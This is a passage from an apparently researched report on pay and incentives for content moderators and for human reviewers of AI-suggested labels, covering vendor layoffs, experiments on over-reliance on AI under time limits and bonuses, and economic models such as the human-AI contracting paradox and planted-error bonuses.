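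Covalen workers went on strike in January 2026. Their union, the CWU (2026), demanded recognition, better redundancy terms, a review of pay, and formal recognition of certain roles, including "Specialist Quality Review". RTÉ reported that Covalen workers in legal operations had already argued in December that role recognition mattered for their pay and careers. Role recognition matters for pay design because a vendor that does not recognize checking as a distinct job has little basis for paying more to people who do it well.

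On April 27, 2026, Covalen told staff that another 720 jobs were at risk, more than 500 of them in AI annotation and others in moderation and quality analysis. The Journal reports that managers blamed "business conditions" and said the decision was "not performance-related". The union blamed Meta's spending on AI. Meta said it would rely less on vendors as it introduced more advanced AI systems, and would report on how those systems performed.

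The union also asked Meta to drop a six-month "cooling-off" period for work at its other vendors. Such a rule makes losing a job harder on experienced workers, because they can't move straight to the employers most likely to want them. They will therefore hesitate to challenge an auditor or miss a speed target.

But the cuts also weaken the incentive to be accurate, because a high score protects a worker from dismissal for poor performance but not from the end of a contract. In Barcelona, Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after losing its contract with Meta. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a minority union has since sued both companies, alleging that the layoffs were retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights. More than half of those affected had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination. The main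 unions had agreed to the redundancy package.

### How platforms and vendors defend their targets

Platforms have a good reason to want quick decisions, because a harmful post can do damage for as long as it stays up. TikTok told the Irish committee that its responsibility was to minimize harm and remove harmful content "as quickly as possible", and that the presence of such content on a platform did not mean moderation was "failing".

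There is also a case for scoring agreement. Newton traces Facebook's emphasis on accuracy to years of criticism for removing both too little and too much. United Nations investigators found that the company had helped spread hate speech during the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar, while others objected when a moderator removed an excerpt from the US Declaration of Independence. If thousands of moderators each followed their own judgment, they would treat similar posts differently, even if each judgment was reasonable. An agreement score gives them a reason to apply the same rules, though it can't correct the auditor's own mistakes.

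A Facebook spokeswoman told Newton that former employees' stories did not reflect the daily experience of most contractors. When Newton visited the Phoenix site, five workers said, with their boss beside them, that they felt safe and supported. One manager there said most of the posts were mild. Mark Davidson, who managed Facebook's vendors, said tracking when people leave their desks was standard in the industry.

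Newer replies deal mostly with welfare. Telus told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that it offers unlimited wellness breaks. Meta says it requires vendors to provide trained support on site 24 hours a day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). This support may well help people who see disturbing material, but it doesn't change how many points or how much pay they lose by spending another minute on a difficult post.

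UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* proposed eight protocols for safer moderation, including an end to unrealistic quotas. Telus told TIME it believed it already complied with all eight, so it seems to regard its own quotas as realistic. An outsider could test that claim by giving moderators more time on a random sample of posts and seeing how many decisions changed.

### How far the comparison with annotation goes

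Many people both moderate content and label data. *AURA* (2024), a study of workers who handle harmful content, reports that 14 of the 22 people interviewed did more than one of three activities: moderating content, labeling data and deliberately testing AI systems for harmful behavior. Most were full-time employees, so the sample may not represent vendors' contractors. But vendors also combine the two kinds of work. Sama, a vendor in Kenya, employed Facebook moderators who told TIME about low pay and intimidation, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025). Meta later used Sama to annotate footage from its smart glasses, then ended the contract, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*.

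Content moderators and data labelers are also managed in similar ways. *Engineered precarities* (2026), published by the German development agency GIZ, finds that both groups must meet volume and accuracy requirements, and that employers tolerate few mistakes. Some workers receive projects, while others work through a continuous queue. Ben Richards of UNI Global Union told UN News (2026) that moderators and data labelers describe the same "extreme pressure" and "constant monitoring". His account fits the complaints about task times that AWU-CWA and TechEquity collected from US data workers.

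Competition gives vendors similar reasons to accept tight targets. Mark Graham, who directs the labor research group Fairwork, told the Bureau that companies can easily move moderation jobs elsewhere, which creates "a race to the bottom" for wages and working conditions. The Indian annotation managers who negotiated targets with their clients faced the same kind of pressure.

Content moderation is a weaker guide to why annotators hurry. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) compared 19 US moderators with 26 people in technology support and data labeling. The groups had similar incomes and working hours, but the moderators spent an average of 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images. Someone watching a violent video may look away early to avoid distress, whatever the pay or target. A reviewer checking the outline of a car has no such reason to hurry, so some of the haste in moderation probably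 has causes that most annotation lacks.

Errors also affect people at different speeds. The author of a wrongly removed post may notice within minutes and appeal, and someone threatened in a post that a moderator left up can report it again. These complaints give the platform evidence of its errors without paying an auditor to find them.

Annotation has no equivalent. If a reviewer approves the chatbot answer with the unsafe storage time for cooked rice, the label goes into the training data and nobody receives a notice. A user may eventually get bad advice from the finished chatbot, but can hardly trace it to one approval among thousands. The client will learn about the error only if it pays someone to check the labels.

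## Experiments that varied effort, time limits and accuracy bonuses

In experiments by Beck and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, people working with AI suggestions were offered a bonus for accuracy, but neither bonus clearly raised their overall accuracy. Changes to the task had clearer effects. People rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in the right answer, and they judged hard items better when they saw the AI's evidence without its verdict. In one of two experiments with timers, people also relied more on the AI when they were timed.

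### Having to type the right value

The experiment by Beck and colleagues, published in the Harvard Data Science Review in April 2026, comes closest to a reviewer's job. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as 533 tonnes for one category of emissions in 2020, and the participant marked the value as correct or incorrect.

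The researchers had in fact prepared the suggestions by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on such tables. Experts had already worked out the right values, so the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong.

The experiment varied three things at random. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggested one, while the rest only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Half could win a bonus for accuracy. The last seven tables were the same for everyone, with four wrong suggestions and three correct ones, and only these tables counted toward the results.

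People who had to type in the right value missed more of the AI's errors but raised fewer false flags. The missed errors are consistent with the incentives of per-item pay. Everyone received £1.95 for the ten tables however long they took, so the extra work earned them nothing more.

Annotators made fewer corrections but also raised fewer false flags, and these effects offset each other, so accuracy didn't fall. The raw figures showed a small gain in accuracy, but this was one of a dozen comparisons and disappeared after adjustment. The drops in corrections and false flags both remained after adjustment.

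A typing requirement could prevent false flags in at least two ways. People with only a vague suspicion may not have bothered to act on it. Others may have looked for a better value, failed to find one and realized that the AI was right. The experiment can't distinguish the first explanation, in which people checked less, from the second, in which they checked better.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on what share of the suggestions is wrong. With four wrong values and three right ones, lowering the catch rate by three percentage points and the false-flag rate by four leaves the total number of reviewer mistakes unchanged. In a batch of 10,000 labels with an AI error rate of 5%, the same changes would mean 15 more missed errors but 380 fewer false flags.

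If every change went straight into the data, the typing requirement would be well worth keeping. If a second person rechecked every flag, the 380 false flags would only take up that person's time, but the 15 missed errors would still reach the client. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the flagged ones, much as Meta did with its masks.

Whether the first three suggested values were right or wrong made no meaningful difference to how likely people were to catch later errors. Those who saw three wrong values either judged each table separately or never noticed that the values were wrong.

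### Which errors people noticed

Participants corrected 82% of typing mistakes, about 77% of errors where the AI had copied a real number from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of errors that broke one of the task's rules, such as the requirement that a value cover the whole company.

One table, from BlackBerry, caused the opposite problem. The suggested value was technically right, but participants could confirm this only if they understood two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Just 21% of answers were right.

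The basic rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, so participants could have consulted them. Yet they spent about as long on tables with wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on tables with right ones (55 seconds). Many of those who approved a rule-breaking value probably didn't suspect it was wrong. They were more like reviewers who believe a wrong label is correct than reviewers who suspect an error but let it pass to save time.

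Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week before the task. The attitudes that best predicted performance were those toward AI and automation. Participants with less favorable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also raised more false flags. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. A vendor that hired only skeptics would need someone to review the extra false flags.

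### Paying for accuracy

Studies of bonuses for crowdworkers had mixed results before AI suggestions became common. Beck and colleagues report that Ho and colleagues (2015) found performance pay could increase engagement, while Shaw and colleagues (2011) and Yin and colleagues (2013) found no effect. Raising the fixed fee did not consistently improve labels either. The most encouraging result for work with an AI came from Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose participants over-relied on the AI less when right answers paid more.

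Beck and colleagues offered a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants. People who could win the bonus made slightly more corrections, including wrong ones, but the difference was too small to matter, and their accuracy did not improve.

Jain and colleagues offered a much larger bonus in their fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, which paid people by the hour. Anyone who completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right received a bonus equal to their hourly rate. They then compared accuracy on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident.

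Among people who worked without the AI's help, accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the sentences the AI had judged wrongly, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. This increase was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that people could do better on hard sentences when a bonus gave them a reason to try.

The bonus did not have this effect when the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were on the screen. On sentences where the verdict was wrong, people who saw it still did significantly worse than people who worked alone for the same bonus. The groups with AI help did the bonus version a week after the no-bonus version, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, there was no sign that doubling an hour's pay eliminates over-reliance on the AI.

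A smaller but more certain reward changed behavior more. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six questions about obscure visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In the version with stakes, participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and could say "I don't know" at no cost.

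When the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a suggested label does, people got 7% of answers right without money at stake and 14% with it. When people had to request the AI's answer, they did so for an average of 5.3 of the six questions without money at stake and 4.5 with it. Their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%, but people with no AI got 27% or 28%. Having money at stake made people defer to the AI less, but they still deferred to it often.

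Participants could answer "I don't know", which resembles skipping a label or escalating it to someone senior. In the experiment where the AI's answers appeared automatically, participants chose this option for 35% of the questions when there was no AI and no stakes. They chose it for only 1% when the AI's answer was on the screen, and for 7% when there were also stakes. A suggested label may therefore discourage reviewers from escalating items they can't judge, even when a wrong answer costs them money.

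Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* found a similar pattern with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, they secretly controlled whether an AI assistant gave right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 when the assistant was wrong. In a later experiment, they paid participants for each right answer and told them how they had done. Overall performance changed, but a faulty assistant still made people less accurate.

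### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues had more success by varying what people saw on the screen. Their AI searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim in a sentence, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. They showed each of nine groups of about 70 people a different selection of this material and had a tenth group work without help.

Showing only search results and quotations raised accuracy on the 280 hard sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. None of the other selections improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right shows why.

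| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

The full output helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so these effects roughly canceled out. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because people could still use a good source when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The researchers warned participants in several places that the AI could be mistaken, but this did not prevent the harm.

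Showing only the AI's verdict, without its reasoning or confidence level, also lowered accuracy on sentences the AI had judged incorrectly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Many suggested labels appear in this form, and they may mislead reviewers less than labels with persuasive explanations.

The researchers also tried showing two opposing arguments, one for each verdict. This avoided over-reliance, but accuracy was 64.9%, slightly lower than for people with no help. This version had about twice as much text as any other, and people may have ignored it.

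For the question about cooked rice, showing only the evidence would mean giving the reviewer a page of food safety advice without revealing that the AI prefers answer B. The reviewer would have to choose an answer instead of approving a suggested label, but this takes longer. All the forms of AI help slowed people down, and search results and quotations slowed them more than most. A vendor that adopted this design without relaxing its handling-time target would be asking reviewers to do more work in the same time.

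The extra time can raise accuracy if people spend it on the sentences the AI is less confident about. The researchers kept the AI's verdicts on the sentences it was confident about and gave each of the rest to several people, who saw only the evidence. Using the majority verdict for each of those sentences, they reached 91.3% accuracy across the whole set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

### Working against a clock

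Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested a time limit similar to a handling-time target. Participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through a list of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw two countdown clocks, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle. The puzzle clock turned red when it ran out, but nothing else happened.

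In an experiment with 316 people, each person worked either with the clocks throughout or without them. Among those who saw the AI's recommendation before answering, the clocks significantly increased over-reliance, measured as how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best. Under the clocks, these people also worked faster than those who got other forms of AI help, and were about as accurate. When an AI is usually right, following it more often can save time without lowering average accuracy, even though more of its errors get through.

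An earlier experiment with 159 people gave a less clear result. Everyone alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Those who saw the recommendation first took 48 seconds per puzzle without the clocks and 39 with them, but over-reliance rose only from 51% to 56%, which could be chance. This seems to be partly because people who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after it was removed, though practice would also have made them faster. If the habit carries over to paid work, a vendor that relaxes a tight target may have to wait before its reviewers slow down.

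Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. In the alternating experiment, they gave the AI's bad answers 42% of the time under time pressure, compared with 56% for people who saw the recommendation first. They also took longer, at 56 seconds per puzzle versus 39. A target of 45 seconds per puzzle would have ruled out answering before seeing the recommendation.

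Other studies of time limits found mostly similar results. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people with more time relied more on their own knowledge and less on the AI's answer. They also cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice, and time pressure could raise or lower reliance depending on the task and on when the pressure began. Shaw and Nave added time pressure in one of their experiments and found that an accurate assistant reduced the harm from it, while a faulty one still lowered accuracy.

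Time pressure could well have a larger effect in a real job than in the alien experiments, because reviewers whose vendor tracks average times risk losing work if they are slow, and the participants did not.

### Less effort when the AI is confident

Even without a time limit, reviewers may save effort by checking less when the AI seems sure. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured this with statements drawn from Wikipedia. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements as true or false after seeing an AI's estimate of the chance that each statement was true. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, and greater accuracy improved their odds of winning $20 in a lottery.

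People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it 100% likely to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely. They were also less likely to look for outside information. This is sensible if the goal is to earn 35 cents, because checking a statement adds little when the AI's rating is almost certainly right.

In the second stage, the researchers compared people who saw the AI's estimates with people who knew only what share of all the statements was true. People who saw the estimates consulted outside sources for fewer statements (63% versus 69%) and spent slightly less time on each (about 45 seconds versus 48). They were still more accurate, at 72.3% compared with 68.9%, so the AI's information more than made up for the reduced effort.

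Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people's own information, apart from what the AI told them, would have led to the right answer. When people saw the AI's estimate, their lost effort lowered this rate by 2.7 percentage points on statements the AI rated as probably false. Across all statements, the drop was close to zero.

The larger problem was that people overruled the AI too often. They would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had followed its estimates, slightly more often than they were when they saw the estimates and made their own judgments. They were too sure of their own conclusions, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. In a labeling job, many of these mistakes would be correct labels flagged as errors, and a bonus for catching errors could easily make the problem worse.

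This looks like the opposite of the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found, but the experiments examined different items. Jain and colleagues looked at the sentences where their AI was least confident and most often wrong. Agarwal and colleagues found that people did better than the AI when it was uncertain and worse when it was confident, so their best design left the confident cases to the AI and gave the rest to people.

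That is good advice for getting the most labels right, but it is less useful to a client that wants human review to expose the AI's systematic faults. An AI can be confidently wrong about a whole class of items, and reviewers will make the least effort on those items or never see them.

People improve accuracy less when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with web search on a sample of the statements, and it was right on 86.4% of them. They predicted that people should still handle 13.9% of cases, but that this would raise overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. They also inspected 20 statements on which the model disagreed with the reference answer, and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. A reviewer whose accuracy bonus depended on matching such reference answers could lose it by answering correctly.

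### Why the bonuses did so little

Beck and colleagues offered a small bonus. One participant in ten won £0.75, so it was worth 7.5 pence on average, about 4% of the fee. At the rate people earned while working on the tables, that would pay for roughly 20 seconds of extra checking spread over ten tables, so a participant who worked this out had little reason to change anything.

The DeepMind result might be due to the low odds of earning the bonus. It can't be due to the bonus being too small, because the bonus doubled an hour's pay. Suppose a person gets 68% of the sentences right and rates 36 of them, about the average number in the comparable groups without a bonus. Their chance of reaching the 80% needed for the bonus is only about 7%. Working harder and raising their accuracy to 75% would increase that chance to 29%, so the extra effort would raise their expected payment by about a fifth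 of the bonus. The threshold also favored people who stopped early, since the person at 68% would have a 38% chance of qualifying after only six ratings.

Marcoccia and colleagues removed this uncertainty by paying or charging people for every answer, and in their later experiments they reminded people of the stakes before each question. Their larger effect suggests that a bonus works less well when people are unlikely to receive it. But their participants often had no way of knowing the answer, so it isn't surprising that many still followed the AI. A reviewer usually has the photograph or text on the screen and can check the AI's label against it.

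Difficulty limits what a bonus can do. People who catch most typing mistakes but miss most rule-breaking values probably need better instructions more than money. Beck and colleagues lean toward this explanation and add that participants were probably already doing their best. People often spent longer on the tables than expected, and some sent messages saying they cared about the task. If they were already trying hard, the bonus could not have increased their effort much, and the result would be weak evidence about reviewers who know how to find errors but don't have enough time.

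Difficulty does not explain everything either, since the DeepMind bonus helped unaided people on the sentences that the AI had judged wrongly. The bonus also slowed people down by about the same amount with or without the AI's help, so those who saw the AI's verdict spent more time with no measurable gain. They may have spent it studying a convincing case for the wrong answer. A bonus can make reviewers spend longer without ensuring that they check independently, which is why *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tied a bonus to answering without the AI.

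The evidence is fairly strong against a prize for the few most accurate reviewers, and weaker against accuracy pay in general. A guaranteed payment for each correct answer has more support, though Marcoccia and colleagues tested it on film trivia rather than labels.

### From a paid study to a vendor's workforce

Errors were far more common in these experiments than in most of the labeling examples so far, where the AI gets 4% or 5% of items wrong.

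| Experiment | Share of AI suggestions that were wrong | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 4 of the 7 scored tables | 10 tables |
| Jain and colleagues | About 40% of the 280 hard sentences | 1 to 3 hours |
| Swaroop and colleagues | 40%, half of them second-best answers | 20 minutes |
| Agarwal and colleagues | About 27% | 30 or 40 statements |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Nearly all | 6 questions |

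Someone who approved every scored value in the emissions experiment would have been right on three of the seven tables and could not have earned a bonus. When the AI's error rate is 5%, approving everything is right 95% of the time. A reviewer may also approve 30 or 40 correct labels in a row before seeing a wrong one. An experiment with ten tables can't show how that affects attention by the end of a shift, and Beck and colleagues note that theirs may have been too short for fatigue to appear.

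Experience can also reverse a result. When Jain and colleagues repeated part of their study after many participants had practiced, accuracy without help across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and quotations that had helped before no longer made a measurable difference. Seeing the AI's full output with its confidence level now lowered accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A vendor's reviewers may do the same task for months, so a design that works on their first day needs testing again later.

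Participants in a short study collect their fee and leave, whereas a vendor's reviewer who works too slowly, or disagrees with an auditor too often, may lose the next month's income. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) tried to recreate some of this pressure by telling workers that they might be rehired for a similar task at double the pay, which it describes as the most important part of the incentive. The prospect of more work is closer to what keeps a contractor careful, or fast, than a bonus of 75 pence.

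AI errors can sway experts too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed to either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' own marks were 22% further from the correct one if they thought an AI had given it than if they thought a person had. When the score was too lenient, the supposed source made no significant difference. A vendor that tested its experts only on harsh scores, or only on lenient ones, could badly misjudge how much they defer to the AI.

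The largest gap is that none of these experiments randomly assigned people to per-item or hourly pay for reviewing the same labels. Beck and colleagues paid a fixed fee and Jain and colleagues paid by the hour, but they used different tasks, so comparing their results can't show which kind of pay leads to better checking. The experiments test the effect of adding a bonus to a pay scheme, but the fivefold difference in earnings between approving and checking comes from the scheme itself.

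## Why paying for accuracy costs more as the AI improves, and how planted errors change this

A vendor could try to make checking worthwhile by fining reviewers for the errors they miss. The reviewer in this example earns 2 cents an item, and takes 5 seconds to approve a label unread or an average of 27.4 seconds to check it. The AI gets 4% of labels wrong, and the vendor audits 2% of the finished items. If the reviewer approves everything, the audit will find a missed error about every 1.75 hours. The fine for each of those errors would have to be about $20 before checking paid as well as approving.

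Now suppose the AI improves until only 0.4% of its labels are wrong. Checking takes almost as long as before, but the auditor finds a missed error only once in every 17 hours an annotator spends approving labels without reading them, so the fine has to be ten times as large, about $200.

If w is the pay per item, a the time to approve unread, T the average time to check and r the share of items the vendor audits, the break-even fine is

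w(1 − a/T) / (rp).

Halving the AI error rate therefore roughly doubles the fine. Auditing every item would cut the fines to 41 cents and $4, but the vendor would then have to pay someone to check the whole batch again.

Fines this large would also leave reviewers badly paid, because the fines work by lowering what reviewers earn from approving without checking to the $2.63 an hour they earn from checking. If the vendor raised the rate per item until careful reviewers earned $14.40 an hour, the fines would have to rise to about $112 and $1,010.

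A careful reviewer would need about 70 hours to earn $200. A reviewer who owes more than their account holds can stop working, and a vendor is unlikely to pursue a contractor in another country for the money. Labor law in many places also limits what employers can deduct from wages. Economists call this constraint limited liability, and usually model it by assuming pay can't fall below zero.

Careful reviewers would also pay fines. One who misses a fifth of the errors would lose about 16% of their pay on average. At an AI error rate of 0.4%, they would pay a $200 fine roughly once every 440 hours of work.

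### Suspension as a substitute for fines

A vendor that can't collect $200 can still withhold work. Suppose it suspends a reviewer for a week whenever an auditor finds an error the reviewer missed. Suppose also that the reviewer has no other income and would otherwise work 29 paid hours that week, the median in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity.

| AI error rate | Average weekly earnings from approving everything | Average weekly earnings from checking everything |
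|---|---|---|
| 4% | $24 | $76 |
| 0.4% | $156 | $83 |

The reviewer who approves everything works for less than two hours between suspensions at the higher error rate, and about 17 hours at the lower rate. They earn enough in those 17 hours to make up for the lost week, so the same suspension no longer deters them.

A permanent ban is a stronger threat, especially to workers who have spent a long time building up an account, because they may have to start again from zero. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that workers need more than two months to complete 5,000 accepted tasks, a common requirement for getting work on crowdwork platforms.

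But a banned worker loses at most what the job is worth, and a ban can easily hit a good reviewer. With an AI error rate of 4%, an auditor would find an error that the careful reviewer had missed about once every 47 hours, even though that reviewer catches 80% of errors. A vendor that banned people for a single missed error would lose its good reviewers within weeks.

### The human-AI contracting paradox

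Paying for correct labels avoids fines but has the same problem. Suppose a reviewer gets a fixed number of items and could earn $12 an hour elsewhere in the time saved by not checking. Checking an item costs the reviewer about 7 cents in lost earnings. If the vendor pays only for correct labels, it has to offer about $1.87 for each one when the AI error rate is 4%, and almost $17 when it is 0.4%. The rewards have to be this large because a reviewer who approves everything without checking would still earn them on 96% or 99.6% of the items.

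Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the Wharton School, named this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox" in 2025. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes their argument that a rational firm may decide against paying for a person and an AI together, even where the combination would produce the best result. The firm may instead delay adopting the AI, use the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because that keeps people alert. Cachon says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

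The paradox depends on reviewers being unable to tell which labels are likely to be wrong. Bastani and Cachon therefore favor AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people can concentrate on the tasks the AI does badly. If an AI labeler made most of its mistakes on night photographs, for example, an annotation vendor could have reviewers concentrate on those. The AI's error rate would be higher there, so reviewers would be more likely to earn something from each check.

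Some evidence suggests that people relax when an AI improves. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI systems of different quality to help them judge résumés. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Those with the worse AI, which was right 75% of the time, were more alert and improved with practice. Agarwal and colleagues saw a similar drop in effort when their AI was confident. These results support the argument that paying for accuracy costs more as the AI improves, but they don't show how much a vendor would have to pay to keep people checking.

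Economists disagree about how this affects workers' pay. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025), a better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the employer has to pay more to motivate effort. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes acceptable work easier to a greater extent than careful work. Careful work then becomes more expensive to motivate, and firms may replace well-paid, demanding jobs with low-paid jobs that require little effort. This can happen even when the demanding jobs create more total value, and it can leave the firm worse off too. Whether reviewers would gain, as in the first model, or lose, as in the second, depends on whether the client keeps buying careful checks.

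### A lower bound on accuracy pay

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the argument from simple rewards to every payment based only on accuracy. In their model, a reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1. Zero effort means submitting the AI's label unchanged. The catch rate q(e) rises with effort, and so does the cost of effort to the reviewer, c(e). The share of correct labels after review is

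1 − p(1 − q(e)).

Paying for accuracy costs more as the AI improves because the gain from catching more errors is multiplied by p, the AI's error rate. If extra effort raises the catch rate from 50% to 60%, accuracy improves by 0.4 percentage points when p is 4%, but by only 0.04 points when p is 0.4%. The reviewer has to make the same extra effort in both cases.

If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct labels, the expected payment per item has to be at least

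C/p,

where C is a constant that depends on how much effort the client wants. Cutting the AI error rate to a tenth raises this minimum tenfold.

A vendor might use a more complicated payment rule, such as paying nothing below 95% accuracy and a large bonus above 99%. For any such rule, Yin and colleagues derive a lower bound that grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. For a reviewer who values every extra dollar equally, the bound is C log(1/p), which rises by a factor of about 1.7 when p falls from 4% to 0.4%. The bound still grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection, but far more slowly.

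In the model, reviewers care only about money and effort. They know the AI's error rate and how much their effort improves the catch rate, and they never change a correct label to a wrong one. Each additional unit of effort is harder for them than the last and raises the catch rate by less. The client can't see their effort, and pay can't fall below zero. A conscientious reviewer would need less money than the reviewers in the model. The bound also wouldn't apply if the client observed the work directly, for instance by checking whether the reviewer opened the source needed to verify a claim.

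Yin and colleagues also treat payment for agreeing with other reviewers as a form of accuracy pay, assuming that those reviewers judge independently. That assumption fails when they have all seen the same suggested label.

The proof of the logarithmic bound also assumes that a single payment rule must keep annotators making an effort at every possible AI error rate. A client that knows the actual error rate can design a cheaper rule.

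Yin and colleagues illustrate their model with q(e) = e and an effort cost of e²/2. At an effort of 0.5, the reviewer catches half of the AI's errors at a cost of 0.125 per item, in whatever unit of money the client uses. A reviewer who receives R for each correct label chooses e to maximize

R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2.

The best choice of effort is e = Rp, so the client has to pay R = e/p per correct label. An effort of 0.5 requires a payment of 10 when p is 5% and 500 when p is 0.1%.

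Suppose the client knows that p is 0.1% and gives the reviewer 10,000 items. The client audits 1,000 of them and pays a single bonus of 8,240 if it finds no mistakes. The reviewer again chooses an effort of 0.5 and wins the bonus about 61% of the time, so the average payment is 0.5 per item instead of almost 500. But the client has to audit 1,000 items, and a reviewer who works as hard as the client intended goes unpaid 39% of the time. If the AI's error rate then fell to 0.01% and the client kept the same rule, the reviewer's effort would drop below 0.1.

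### A bonus for correcting planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors for reviewers to find. For each item, the client decides at random whether to replace the AI's label with a wrong one. The client already knows the right answers to the altered items and pays a bonus if the reviewer corrects them. The reviewer can't tell which items were altered, so they have to check every item to earn the bonuses.

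If the client plants errors in a share ρ of the items and pays a bonus b for each one corrected, a reviewer who values every extra dollar equally chooses the effort at which

ρb × q′(e) = c′(e).

The left side is how much a little more effort adds to the expected bonus, and the right side is the burden it adds for the reviewer. Neither side depends on the AI error rate, p. In the illustration, effort equals ρb, so a bonus of 10 on 5% of items produces an effort of 0.5 at any error rate.

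| AI error rate | Reward per correct label | Average accuracy pay per item | Average planted-error bonus per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 9.75 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.25 |

Planted errors are much cheaper even at 5%, where the accuracy reward and the bonus are both 10, because annotators earn the reward on nearly every item but the bonus on only one in 40. These figures exclude any basic fee and the cost of making the planted errors.

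For the reviewer paid 2 cents an item, with errors planted in 5% of the work, the bonus that makes full checking pay as well as approving is about $2.02 when the AI error rate is 4% and $1.86 when it is 0.4%. The bonus falls slightly because there are fewer real errors to correct, whereas the fine had to rise from $20 to $200 over the same range. The careful reviewer also earns $14.40 an hour instead of $2.63.

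The client pays about 12 cents an item for this instead of 2. The extra cost over paying someone to approve everything works out to about $2.70 per real error removed at the higher error rate and about $25 at the lower one. Planted errors keep the price of an hour's careful checking stable, but they don't make real errors more common, so a client with a very accurate AI still has to decide whether removing an error is worth about $25.

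### Forced errors on a blockchain and fake guns in luggage

Computer scientists had also used planted errors to get calculations checked. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, describe TrueBit, a system in which one participant carries out a computation for a fee and others check the answer. They reasoned that people paid just for checking would have no reason to check properly, and that people paid only for finding errors wouldn't take part if they expected to find none. TrueBit therefore forces a wrong answer in about one task in 1,000 and pays a large jackpot to whoever reports it.

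The person doing the computation prepares a right and a wrong answer in advance, and unpredictable random numbers determine which one to submit. If the wrong one is submitted, the right one replaces it later, so the customer still gets a correct result.

The bonus for catching a planted error has to be larger when planted errors are rarer. If errors were planted in 1% of items instead of 5%, the bonus for the reviewer paid 2 cents an item would have to rise from about $2 to $9. At TrueBit's rate of one in 1,000, it would be about $90, and a careful reviewer would encounter a planted error less than once every seven hours. Teutsch and Reitwießner note that people may want extra pay to accept such irregular rewards. They estimate that checking would add between 500% and 5,000% to the cost of a computation.

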